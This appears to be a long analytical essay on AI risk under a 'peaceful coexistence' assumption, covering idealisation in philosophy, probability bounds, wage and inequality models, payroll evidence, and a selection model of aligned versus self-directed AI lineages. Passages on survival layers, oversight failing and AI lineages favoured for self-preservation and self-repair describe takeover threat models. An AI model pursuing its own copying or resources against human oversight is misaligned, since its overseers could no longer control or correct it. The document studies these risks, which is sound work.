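In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a more demanding test. He supposes that technology has matured, nobody is poor and people have solved the great political problems, and then asks what they would live for. He distinguishes two ways human effort could become unnecessary. In the milder case, machines do all the paid work, and people turn to hobbies, families and self-improvement. In the deeper case, these pursuits lose their practical point too, because a drug keeps you as fit as an hour at the gym would, a device teaches you Greek overnight, and a robot looks after your children better than you can.

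In Bostrom's view, people living this way could still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, challenges they invent for themselves, and ties to other people and traditions that no machine can take over, so he does not conclude that their lives would be empty. The world of 2150 passes the test of purpose if these are enough for a good life, but not if a good life also needs work that would otherwise go undone.

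Abundance produces this loss, so making the AI kinder would not prevent it. An AI that cared about humanity as a whole might make it worse by offering more help, unless it also understood when to hold back.

### What kind of simplification peace is

The choice of outcome affects how safe it is to leave conflict out. *Galilean Idealization* (Ernan McMullin, 1985) traces the method of studying one cause apart from others back to Galileo's work on falling bodies. Scientists can remove the other causes in an experiment or only in thought, and later scientists can add them back to improve the prediction. Galileo could experiment by rolling balls down slopes, but an analysis of AI risk can remove conflict only in thought, because nobody can run a civilisation twice, once with conflict and once without.

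Michael Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, separated this method from another that looks similar. In Galilean idealisation, the false assumption is a convenience that scientists expect to remove as their methods improve. A minimal model includes only the factors that make a difference to the result, and nobody plans to add the rest. His example is the Ising model of a magnet, which represents atoms as points on a grid that point either up or down. It ignores nearly everything else about real atoms, yet it helps explain why a magnet suddenly loses its magnetism when heated. (Weisberg's third kind uses several incompatible models of the same thing, because no single one serves every purpose.)

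An analyst who assumes peace only for convenience should later repeat the analysis with conflict included. Treating peace as part of a minimal model makes a stronger claim, that conflict hardly matters to the harm being studied. That claim is reasonable for some outcomes. If machines do a clerk's job for a tenth of the cost, the clerk's wage will come under pressure whether or not other machines are sabotaging power stations. The claim is much less reasonable for extinction, since RAND's scenarios all require an attack. The analyst therefore has to check how much conflict affects the particular outcome being measured.

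### Full compliance and its critics

Political philosophers have argued for decades about a similar assumption. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1971) worked out principles for a society in which practically everyone complies with them. He left crime, civil disobedience and unjust war largely for later, because he thought people needed to know what justice requires before they could deal with injustice systematically. Philosophers call this approach ideal theory. The peaceful baseline assumes less, since humans and AI systems that never attack each other may still treat each other unfairly. The AI analyst also uses the baseline to predict consequences, whereas Rawls used his assumption to choose principles.

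Charles Mills (2005) objected in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* that Rawls's method leaves out oppression, which has shaped every actual society. Mills accepted that all theories leave out detail, but he argued that this omission distorts the picture and suits people who have never suffered oppression. An analysis of peaceful trade with AI could have the same flaw. If it starts from current property rights and ignores how people acquired them, it treats a fortune built on fraud the same as one built on honest work. Assuming peace could also suit AI companies, which might prefer a debate about unemployment to one about whether their systems will attack people.

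Amartya Sen made a different objection in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). People can see that ending a famine is an improvement without having a picture of perfect justice, just as they can compare the heights of two other mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. The available option most similar to the ideal is also not always the best. Someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

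Sen's wine example has a practical consequence for AI. If people dismantle their defences and stop inspecting AI systems while some of those systems still deceive them, the world looks more like the peaceful baseline, because one side no longer guards against conflict. But it is more dangerous than before. A finding that full peace is safe therefore doesn't show that one-sided peace is safe.

Defenders of ideal theory have answered both critics. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, A. John Simmons (2010) replied to Sen that a series of reforms can stop short of justice even if each one is an improvement. A climber who always goes uphill may reach the top of a small hill and have to come down again, so it helps to know where the highest peak is. Tommie Shelby (2013) replied to Mills that people need principles of justice to recognise what is unjust and needs correcting. These replies defend ideal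 theory as a goal or a standard, and the peaceful baseline is neither, since a peaceful world might be a terrible one. The baseline has to be justified by what it helps analysts discover about causes, and that justification fails if they never put conflict back into the analysis.

### From the peaceful world to the whole risk

With B for the peaceful baseline and H for the chosen bad outcome, the earlier equation for the overall risk becomes

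P(H) = P(B) × P(H | B) + P(not B) × P(H | not B)

Suppose an analyst thinks that peace has a probability of 0.6, and that harm has a probability of 0.3 with peace and 0.7 without it. The overall probability of harm is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46.

An analyst who has studied only the peaceful case does not know the 0.7 but can still bound the total. It is at least 0.18, because peaceful futures alone contribute that much, and at most 0.58, the total if every future without peace ended badly.

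If harm has a probability of 0.3 given peace, the overall risk is at least 0.3 only if futures without peace are no safer than peaceful ones. They might be safer, because "not B" includes every future in which humans resist, as well as those in which AI systems attack. Workers might sabotage data centres early on and stop firms from replacing people until governments had passed better laws. If peace had a probability of 0.6, and harm had a probability of only 0.1 without it, the total would be 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. Anyone claiming an overall risk of at least 0.3 therefore has to argue that resistance would not have helped.

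The lower limit also depends heavily on P(B). With a residual risk of 0.3, an analyst who gives peace a probability of 0.01 can say only that the total risk is at least 0.003. On a strict reading of the clauses, P(B) is practically zero, because one system deceiving one official to gain power would violate them. An analyst who wants to use the formula should therefore define B more loosely, for example as a future in which active resistance is too rare or too weak to affect the outcome.

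### Finding peace and imposing it

"The probability of harm under peace" can mean either the share of peaceful futures that go badly or the chance that things would go badly if conflict were removed from the world as it is. These can differ because whatever made a future peaceful may also have made it safer in other ways. For example, a state with institutions strong enough to inspect AI systems properly can probably also collect taxes and pay pensions.

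Suppose that half of all possible futures have strong institutions and half have weak ones.

| | Strong institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of peace | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of harm if there is peace | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The overall probability of peace is then still 0.6. Three quarters of the peaceful futures have strong institutions, so the probability of harm among them is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. But if someone imposed peace on every future without changing its institutions, half of the futures would still have weak institutions, and the probability of harm would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

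Statisticians write the second quantity as P(H | do(B)), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. This quantity suits the question of how much danger would remain if technical research made every AI system peaceful and changed nothing else. The value to use in the formula for the total is 0.3, and 0.4 would give 0.52 instead of 0.46. Most thought experiments about peaceful AI impose peace by keeping today's laws and labour markets and removing the attackers, so their results cannot be put directly into the formula.

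The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Some futures may be peaceful because humans have already lost too much power to fight. If many peaceful futures are like this, they are worse than the ones an analyst would get by imposing peace on the present world.

### Arguing by concession

The peaceful baseline is also useful in debate. When a sceptic says that AI will never turn on humanity, the analyst can grant this for the sake of argument and try to show that serious harm could follow anyway. If the argument works, the sceptic can no longer dismiss the danger just by saying that machines have no reason to hate people.

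RAND made the opposite concession. Its researchers were sceptical about extinction, so they granted that AI might want to kill everyone and asked whether it could. Both approaches grant a premise that favours the other side, then test what risk remains. Their results are compatible, because extinction by weapons may require intent even if disempowerment does not.

A concession strengthens an argument only if the conceded point would have helped the person conceding it. Assuming that AI is peaceful usually helps the sceptic, because it removes a source of danger, but assuming that humans are peaceful may help the pessimist, because it removes a possible defence. The baseline assumes both, so a pessimist who relies on it cannot present all of it as a concession. In a debate, it may be fairer to assume only that AI is peaceful and let the sceptic say how humans would respond.

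Assuming peaceful coexistence can also mislead readers. If they read only about AI that obeys the law, they may conclude that the writer considers an attack impossible.

### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, approached the probability of disaster from the other end. They started from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Then they listed the ways in which humanity could survive for the next few thousand years:

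- **Technical plateau**: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau**: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment**: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight**: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues treat these as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying together the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The result rises to about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Someone who trusts alignment most might give the four layers chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and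 40%, which results in 21.6%.

Cappelen and colleagues report a risk of roughly 24% to 81% if each of the four layers has a 5% to 25% chance of working, but multiplying the chances of failure gives a lower figure of about 32%. The estimate also depends on the number of layers. If each of the four has an even chance of working, the risk is 6.25%, and adding a fifth with the same chance would cut it to about 3.1%. An optimist can therefore lower the estimate by thinking of more ways to survive, provided that each could still work after the others had failed. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete.

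They also argue that telling the story this way puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, who must explain how humanity will survive. For example, to keep the danger at or below 5%, a sceptic who sees at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us must see at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work. This is a useful demand, but the order of the questions does not change the facts, and the pessimist still has to explain how each layer would fail.

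In *Defending Alignment*, a reply in the same journal, Svarc made this point against the alignment layer. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that companies will build AI workers to serve some people at the expense of others, and that AI systems will compete with humans for scarce resources and for control. Svarc answered that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states also favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but nobody would conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. One would expect an argument for that conclusion to include a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders who might use them.

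Cappelen and colleagues had also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal and that intelligent agents will therefore tend to seek them. Svarc considered this too weak. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it does not follow that he should always want more. For an AI to threaten humanity, pursuing power would have to be the best way to achieve a wide range of its goals, even if that meant destroying humanity. The original paper does not defend that stronger claim.

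Svarc's objection is convincing about extinction but weaker about loss of autonomy, which both sides also count as destruction. States have often taken away a conquered people's ability to run their own lives without killing them all, so the comparison with states is less reassuring about autonomy.

Assuming peaceful coexistence makes it harder to explain how AI would harm people, because the explanation can't be an attack. Critch and Tsimerman try to offer an explanation in their farmland example, in which ordinary buying and selling leads to famine. Cappelen and colleagues would probably count this famine as a failure of alignment only if the robots' goals were to blame. If the robots wanted only to honour their contracts, all four layers could appear to be working while people starved.

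## Working out incomes and ownership when AI only trades

If everyone honours their contracts, people go hungry only when they can sell too little, own too little and receive too little from others. To study when that would happen, economists can use a simple version of the peaceful baseline, in which AI systems trade, obey the law and respect property.

### What comparative advantage promises

The usual reassurance about wages is based on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they give up different amounts of one good to make another.

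Suppose a translator and a machine can both translate pages and bake bread.

| | Pages per hour | Loaves per hour | What one loaf costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1 | 1 | 1 page |
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 pages |

The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to bake a loaf, it could translate five pages. In the time she takes to bake one, she could translate only one page. She should therefore bake while the machine translates. Working alone for eight hours, she could bake 6 loaves and translate 2 pages. If a loaf trades for three pages, she can bake 8 loaves, trade one and end up with 7 loaves and 3 pages. The machine's owner also gains, by giving up three pages for a loaf instead of the five the machine could have translated in the time it takes to bake one.

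The same reasoning suggests that even a vastly superior AI would have some use for people. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* (Benzell and Fradkin) mentions a common version of this argument, in which AI is to humans as humans are to ants. Trade with humans could still be worthwhile for the AI, because its time has other uses.

However, comparative advantage guarantees only that the translator is better off trading with the machine than not trading with it. It doesn't guarantee her a minimum income, or as much as she earned before the machine arrived. If few people could translate back then, a page might have sold for four loaves, so that a day's work earned her 32. Now she earns eight. If her food and rent cost the equivalent of ten loaves a day, she can't live on her work.

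### The wage ceiling

The example so far has a fixed number of machines, but owners can build more whenever doing so is profitable. Suppose a machine costs $10 an hour to run, including the chips and electricity. The 20 loaves it makes in that hour then cost $0.50 each, ignoring the flour. A bakery will not keep paying the former translator more than $0.50 an hour, or $4 for an eight-hour day, because it could get the loaf she makes in an hour from another machine for $0.50.

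She is still very poor, even though she now has the best possible terms of trade. A translated page costs $0.10, so she can buy five pages with one loaf, and she receives the whole gain from trade.

The ceiling on wages varies with the work. If it takes $300 of computing to replace an hour of surgery, a surgeon can earn up to $300 an hour. Competition among workers can push wages below the ceiling. As computing gets cheaper, the ceiling falls in dollars, but so do the prices of things that machines make. Rent may not fall, because machines can't make more land in the town centre.

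The ceiling follows from cheap copying and free competition, which the baseline allows, and not from peace. A law against machine bakeries would lift the ceiling. Destroying their ovens would too, but the baseline rules out violence.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo worked out what the ceiling implies in the long run. He assumes competitive markets, AI that can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and a supply of computing power that grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, but only if bottleneck work expands or becomes extremely valuable.

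Restrepo proves that AI will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Before AI, output depended on combining people with machines. After AI, their contributions add up, so extra machines no longer make a worker more productive. A person earns A times the computing power their work saves, and this amount stays the same however large Q becomes.

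Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy could one day perform 10^54 operations per second. The upper end of the range he uses for a human brain is 10^18 operations per second, so the economy would have more than a hundred trillion trillion times the capacity of eight billion people's brains.

This is compatible with Ricardo's principle, although the principle seems to imply that AI and humans should each specialise. Restrepo argues that human work would stay fixed while AI work kept growing. An economy with a hundred times as many translations and no more bread would be badly unbalanced, so the owners of machines would start baking too. The principle allows a trader much larger than its partner to produce both goods and thereby set their relative price.

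Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce as they used to. If they produced more there than they earned outside, moving them would increase total output. An efficient market would already have made that change, so they must earn at least as much outside.

This argument is about workers as a group, so a translator may lose while a plumber gains. It also holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI firms for them. Restrepo grants that the argument then fails for wages, but replies that wages plus the income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does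 own them, but a tenant who owns no land would pay the higher rent without receiving any of it.

### The race between automation and investment

Restrepo's main results describe where the economy ends up, while *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change on the way. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing, and assume that machines can do harder tasks each year. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another.

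Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Capital includes machines, power plants and factories, and one unit of it does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. Workers earn more than the equivalent machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. Above that threshold, there are too many workers for the tasks that only humans can do, so some have to compete with machines on automated tasks. This pulls everyone's wage down to what a unit of capital earns. Automation brings the economy closer to the threshold, while investment in capital raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh call this a race and simulate four versions of it.

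| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
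| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years are inputs to the model, which Korinek and Suh took from an estimate that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The results depend mostly on whether some tasks always remain beyond machines, which the model cannot determine. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes from the differences between the scenarios that economic policy needs to be adaptive.

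With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage is about 1.4 units of output at the beginning and 0.5 after the collapse, a fall of nearly two thirds. In the baseline AGI scenario, output then grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while the wage stays at 0.5.

Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and workers lose their advantage over machines after about 25. If AI also speeds up research, labour and capital become more productive, and wages can rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they did not model them together.

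Korinek and Suh's main model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household does not become poor, because it gains more from its capital than it loses in wages. To find out who would be poor, an analyst has to divide the household into people who own different amounts of capital.

### Who owns the machines

Suppose two people each work 2,000 hours a year. One has $200,000 invested at 5%, which pays $10,000 a year, and the other owns nothing. At $25 an hour, the investor receives $60,000 a year and the other person receives $50,000. If the wage falls to $0.50 an hour, they receive $11,000 and $1,000. The investor then has 11 times the other person's income, up from 1.2 times, although the investment has not changed.

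The assumption of peaceful coexistence includes respect for property. This protects the investor's savings from AI systems that might otherwise take them, but it gives no income to someone who has no property.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, examines how far such inequality could go. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are worth less when there are too few workers to use them, and they make each worker's labour more valuable. So when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered their own returns and raised other people's wages. This correction stops once machines can do the work without people.

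American figures suggest how unequal incomes could then become. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to 0.75 as well. The highest national figure for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

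But people own different mixes of assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of the public shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for shares at well over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

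The gap could also keep widening. Suppose the person with $200,000 earns 5% and reinvests half of it, while someone with $200 million earns 7% and reinvests nine tenths. The second fortune starts out 1,000 times as large as the first and is about 6,000 times as large after 50 years. Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have caught up with rich ones largely by employing underused workers to run imported equipment, and they could no longer do this if the equipment didn't need workers.

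Trammell and Patel say in a note that wages might even be very high in absolute terms, so inequality need not mean poverty. Their essay is about shares of income, so we can't conclude from it that anyone would go hungry. A reader objected that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, may end up owning most of the capital. That depends on whether the law lets AI systems own property.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, identified two claims in the essay: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to stop inequality becoming extreme. The second claim needs more support because it also requires every other remedy to fail.

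### What could keep incomes up

Some buyers specifically want a human to do the work. If an audience pays to hear a human singer, no amount of computing can provide the same thing, so the wage ceiling does not apply. Restrepo assumes there are no such cases. He suggests that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if an AI had the skill of the world's best, knew you perfectly and never got tired. Many patients might switch to the AI, but it is harder to imagine football fans giving up human players.

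Trammell and Patel set a weaker condition for full automation. Some singers can remain human, as long as people do not rapidly shift their spending towards them as machine-made music becomes plentiful. If output grew to 100 times its present level and people spent even 1% of it on human work, total wages would equal everything the economy produces today. Those wages could still be very unequal, since a few singers might attract most of the audience.

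Unlike concerts, some jobs would stay human only through a political decision. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as judge, priest and lawmaker, which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. Parliament would have to reserve judging for humans, and keep doing so even if AI judges turned out to be fairer.

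The $0.50 ceiling is based on a machine that costs $10 an hour to run. If a chip shortage raised that cost to $600 an hour, the former translator could earn up to $30 an hour. Restrepo finds that when computing power is what limits automation, total wages rise continuously and workers have time to change jobs. When the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a single breakthrough can cut the wages of everyone who does that task.

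Chips can be scarce without government action, but the protection this scarcity gives is temporary. High computing prices attract investment, and Korinek and Suh expect returns on computing to fall eventually to those on other capital, though they say this may take a long time.

A government could prolong the delay by limiting automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down, so wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what it could have produced. Allowing the automation, taxing the output and sharing the proceeds would leave far more for everyone, if people could rely on the state to do it.

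**Taxes and transfers.** Paying $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, which is most of what the world produces now. If output were ten times as large, the same payments would take up less than a tenth of it. The economy would take about 14 years to reach that size at the baseline AGI scenario's 18% annual growth, and people would still need an income in the meantime.

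Trammell and Patel think redistribution should be easier in one respect, because the state would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to get them to work hard. But taxing capital would slow growth more than it does now, and owners could move their capital abroad faster. They imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new money into one after the other raises its tax. The country receiving the new money would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at an interest rate of 5%, but after only a year at 100%.

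The peaceful baseline helps only a little here. AI firms that obey the law will pay the tax they owe, but they may lawfully build their next factory where taxes are lower. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on a common tax, and each has a reason to undercut the others. The baseline also does not imply that governments will want to redistribute, and they may have less reason to once they no longer depend on workers.

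**Broad ownership.** Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. They would also make it easier for small investors to pool their money and earn returns that only large investors can get now. People with savings could buy shares today without a new law, but somebody else would have to provide shares for the quarter of Americans with no wealth.

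A single handout might not last. Someone who sold their shares and spent the money would have no wage to buy them back with, and their children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a maximum spending rate for people with little capital and a minimum for the rich. Under either rule, the state would have to monitor private fortunes permanently. People would have to pass the rules first, but law-abiding AI systems could then administer them.

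### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that processes wages for other firms, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do.

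Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

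Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that an occupation requires, some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler blame working from home for weak hiring of young people. New employees need supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues (The Irish Times, *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring?*, 2026), and both are harder at a distance. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to AI seems to predict less hiring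 of young people when considered alone. When they included remote work in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

Other research published in 2026 also suggests that remote work may have hurt young workers. Fortune (2026) reported Federal Reserve research finding that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

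The two explanations are hard to separate because a language model can often do the same jobs that people can do at home on a laptop. The estimate therefore depends on the smaller number of jobs that fit only one explanation, such as that of a bank clerk who must stand at a counter but does work that software could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, and one of their measures comes from Lambert and Schindler.

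The timing gives each side some support. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. AI therefore can't have started it. But the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, which is harder to blame on the shift to remote work that began in 2020. Both causes may have contributed. The newsletter argues that remote work prepared the way for AI by putting routine office tasks into a form machines could read.

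Settling this dispute would not test the long-run claim about wages. The payroll study compares groups of workers within one economy, and young people can move between occupations without the general demand for labour falling. The adjustment so far has also been in jobs rather than basic pay, whereas the wage ceiling is a claim about pay. A more relevant measurement would compare the wage for an hour of work with the full cost of the computing that could replace it, including the cost of checking and correcting the results.

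Healthy employment figures would not refute the claim either. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. Payroll records from an economy where machines can do 70% of tasks would therefore show rising wages whether or not machines would ever do the rest.

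## Working out population growth and selection when no one intends harm

Models of wages usually treat machines as much the same. But companies keep choosing which AI systems to run more of, and after enough of these choices, the systems in use may behave very differently from the first ones.

Suppose two honest AI services keep the accounts of small firms. The first spends a tenth of its time teaching clients to read their own accounts, and the second spends that time finding new clients. Each service's income pays for the next year's copies, so the second service's copies double every year while the first's grow by a factor of 1.8. If they start with equal numbers, the second has nearly three times as many copies after 10 years and about eight times as many after 20. By then, almost nine in ten of the copies do no teaching, even though neither service was trying to survive and nobody decided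 that the teaching should stop.

Selection requires only that systems differ, that the differences carry over from one version to the next, and that they affect how many copies people make. AI systems can meet all three conditions. Owners copy the software that earns the most, investors fund the companies that grow fastest, and developers replace old models with new ones built by the same methods as the best-selling ones.

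People currently do the selecting, so the process is more like breeding dogs than the evolution of wolves. Dogs are friendly because breeders wanted friendly dogs. If clients valued the lessons enough to pay for them, the first service could grow as fast as the second. Selection becomes a problem mainly when the people who benefit from a behaviour don't pay for it, or when copying no longer depends on human choices.

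Farmer and Belin argued in 1991 that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control, and that people should act early to shape its evolution. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to the AI industry. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, he examined how competition among developers can favour systems that tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources. In their own preprint from November 2026, Lo and Zhao work out when competition would instead favour AI that helps people.

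### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao measure the AI population in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts a few months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

In each cycle, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more copies, while an aligned instance spends a fraction of its earnings, c, on a service to people, such as public health work. Christiano uses "aligned" differently. An AI that faithfully follows its owner's order to expand as fast as possible has intent alignment, but it is self-directed in this model.

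Self-directed instances multiply faster in ordinary cycles, but aligned ones may still outnumber them in the long run. The instances of a lineage share software, data and infrastructure, so a single fault can hit all of them at once. For example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at the same time on one mathematical problem in September 2026. After a shared failure, people do much of the work of restoring the systems. If they mostly restore the ones that have helped them, helping acts as insurance for a lineage, which grows more slowly in ordinary cycles but is more likely to be restored after a failure.

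### A toy case

This example simplifies the model and uses round numbers. Half of all cycles are normal and half bring a shock. In a normal cycle, each self-directed copy becomes three and the number of aligned copies stays the same. In a shock, every copy fails, and people restore only the aligned ones.

If f is the share of copies that are aligned, a normal cycle multiplies the lineage by 3 − 2f and a shock multiplies it by f. One of each multiplies it by (3 − 2f)f.

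| Aligned share | Normal cycle | Shock | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lineage with no aligned copies does best on average, since it triples half the time, but the first shock wipes it out, however many times it has tripled. A fully aligned lineage stays the same size. The best share of aligned copies is 0.75, at which the lineage grows by 12.5% over each pair of cycles. Lineages that happen to have this share end up with the most copies, even though no copy chooses it in order to survive.

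Suppose people can't always tell which copies have helped them, so they also restore half of the self-directed ones. The factor for a shock becomes 0.5 + 0.5f, and the best share drops to 0.25. The lineage then grows by about 56% over a pair of cycles, so restoring copies less selectively produces more AI and less help. If people restore 60% or more of the self-directed copies, the best share is zero.

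These figures assume that copies behave independently, which Lo and Zhao also assume in their main model. But copies of the same software might well all do the same thing, in which case mixing would offer no protection and selection would favour either complete alignment or none. With the numbers above, alignment would disappear once people restored more than a third of the self-directed copies.

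### When alignment appears

In the full model, people restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. At s = 0.5, people restore both kinds equally often and selection never favours alignment. Above that, if people give AI no rewards in normal cycles, selection favours an aligned share of

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

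Here p is the probability of a shock, a is how much AI can restore without people, and h is how much people can restore. The first term of the formula is the value of the insurance. The second is the value lost because people also restore systems that did not help, and the third is the value lost because AI can repair itself. The share is zero if the formula gives a number below zero, and one if it gives a number above one.

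Suppose shocks come in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of an instance's earnings. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the aligned share is at most 20%. That maximum falls to about 8% when people target correctly 90% of the time, and to zero when they do so 85% of the time. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once AI can do about a fifth as much restoration as people can.

Rewards in normal cycles work better. If aligned instances receive enough extra to cover the cost of helping, selection favours complete alignment, with or without shocks. With a cost of 10% and nine in ten judgements correct, the reward would have to be at least 12.5% of an instance's normal earnings. Customers already pay for some kinds of help, so the insurance matters most for help that has no paying customer, such as preventing an epidemic.

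### How the incentive can wear away

Instead of relying on people for protection, a lineage could invest in its own ability to recover. Lo and Zhao compare how much restoration a lineage gets per unit of earnings spent on helping people and on self-repair. Selection favours whichever gives more. In one of their examples, shocks come in 5% of cycles, helping costs 10% and targeting is 95% accurate, so the optimal aligned share is about 45%. As self-repair technology improves, this share stays the same until self-repair becomes the better investment, then drops straight to zero. A gradual technical improvement could therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour, with little warning from how helpful AI had been before.

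Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If human engineers can restore 1,000 systems after a failure, their help is worth a lot to a population of 2,000 and almost nothing to a population of a million. Lo and Zhao call this dilution. They prove that if AI can keep growing without human help, dilution eventually ends alignment for good. If AI cannot grow without people, its numbers can't increase indefinitely, and in their simulation alignment returned each time shocks had reduced the population. The argument also assumes that engineers can repair only a limited number of systems, as when they replace burnt-out chips. A software patch can fix every copy at once, so its value to each copy does not fall as copies multiply.

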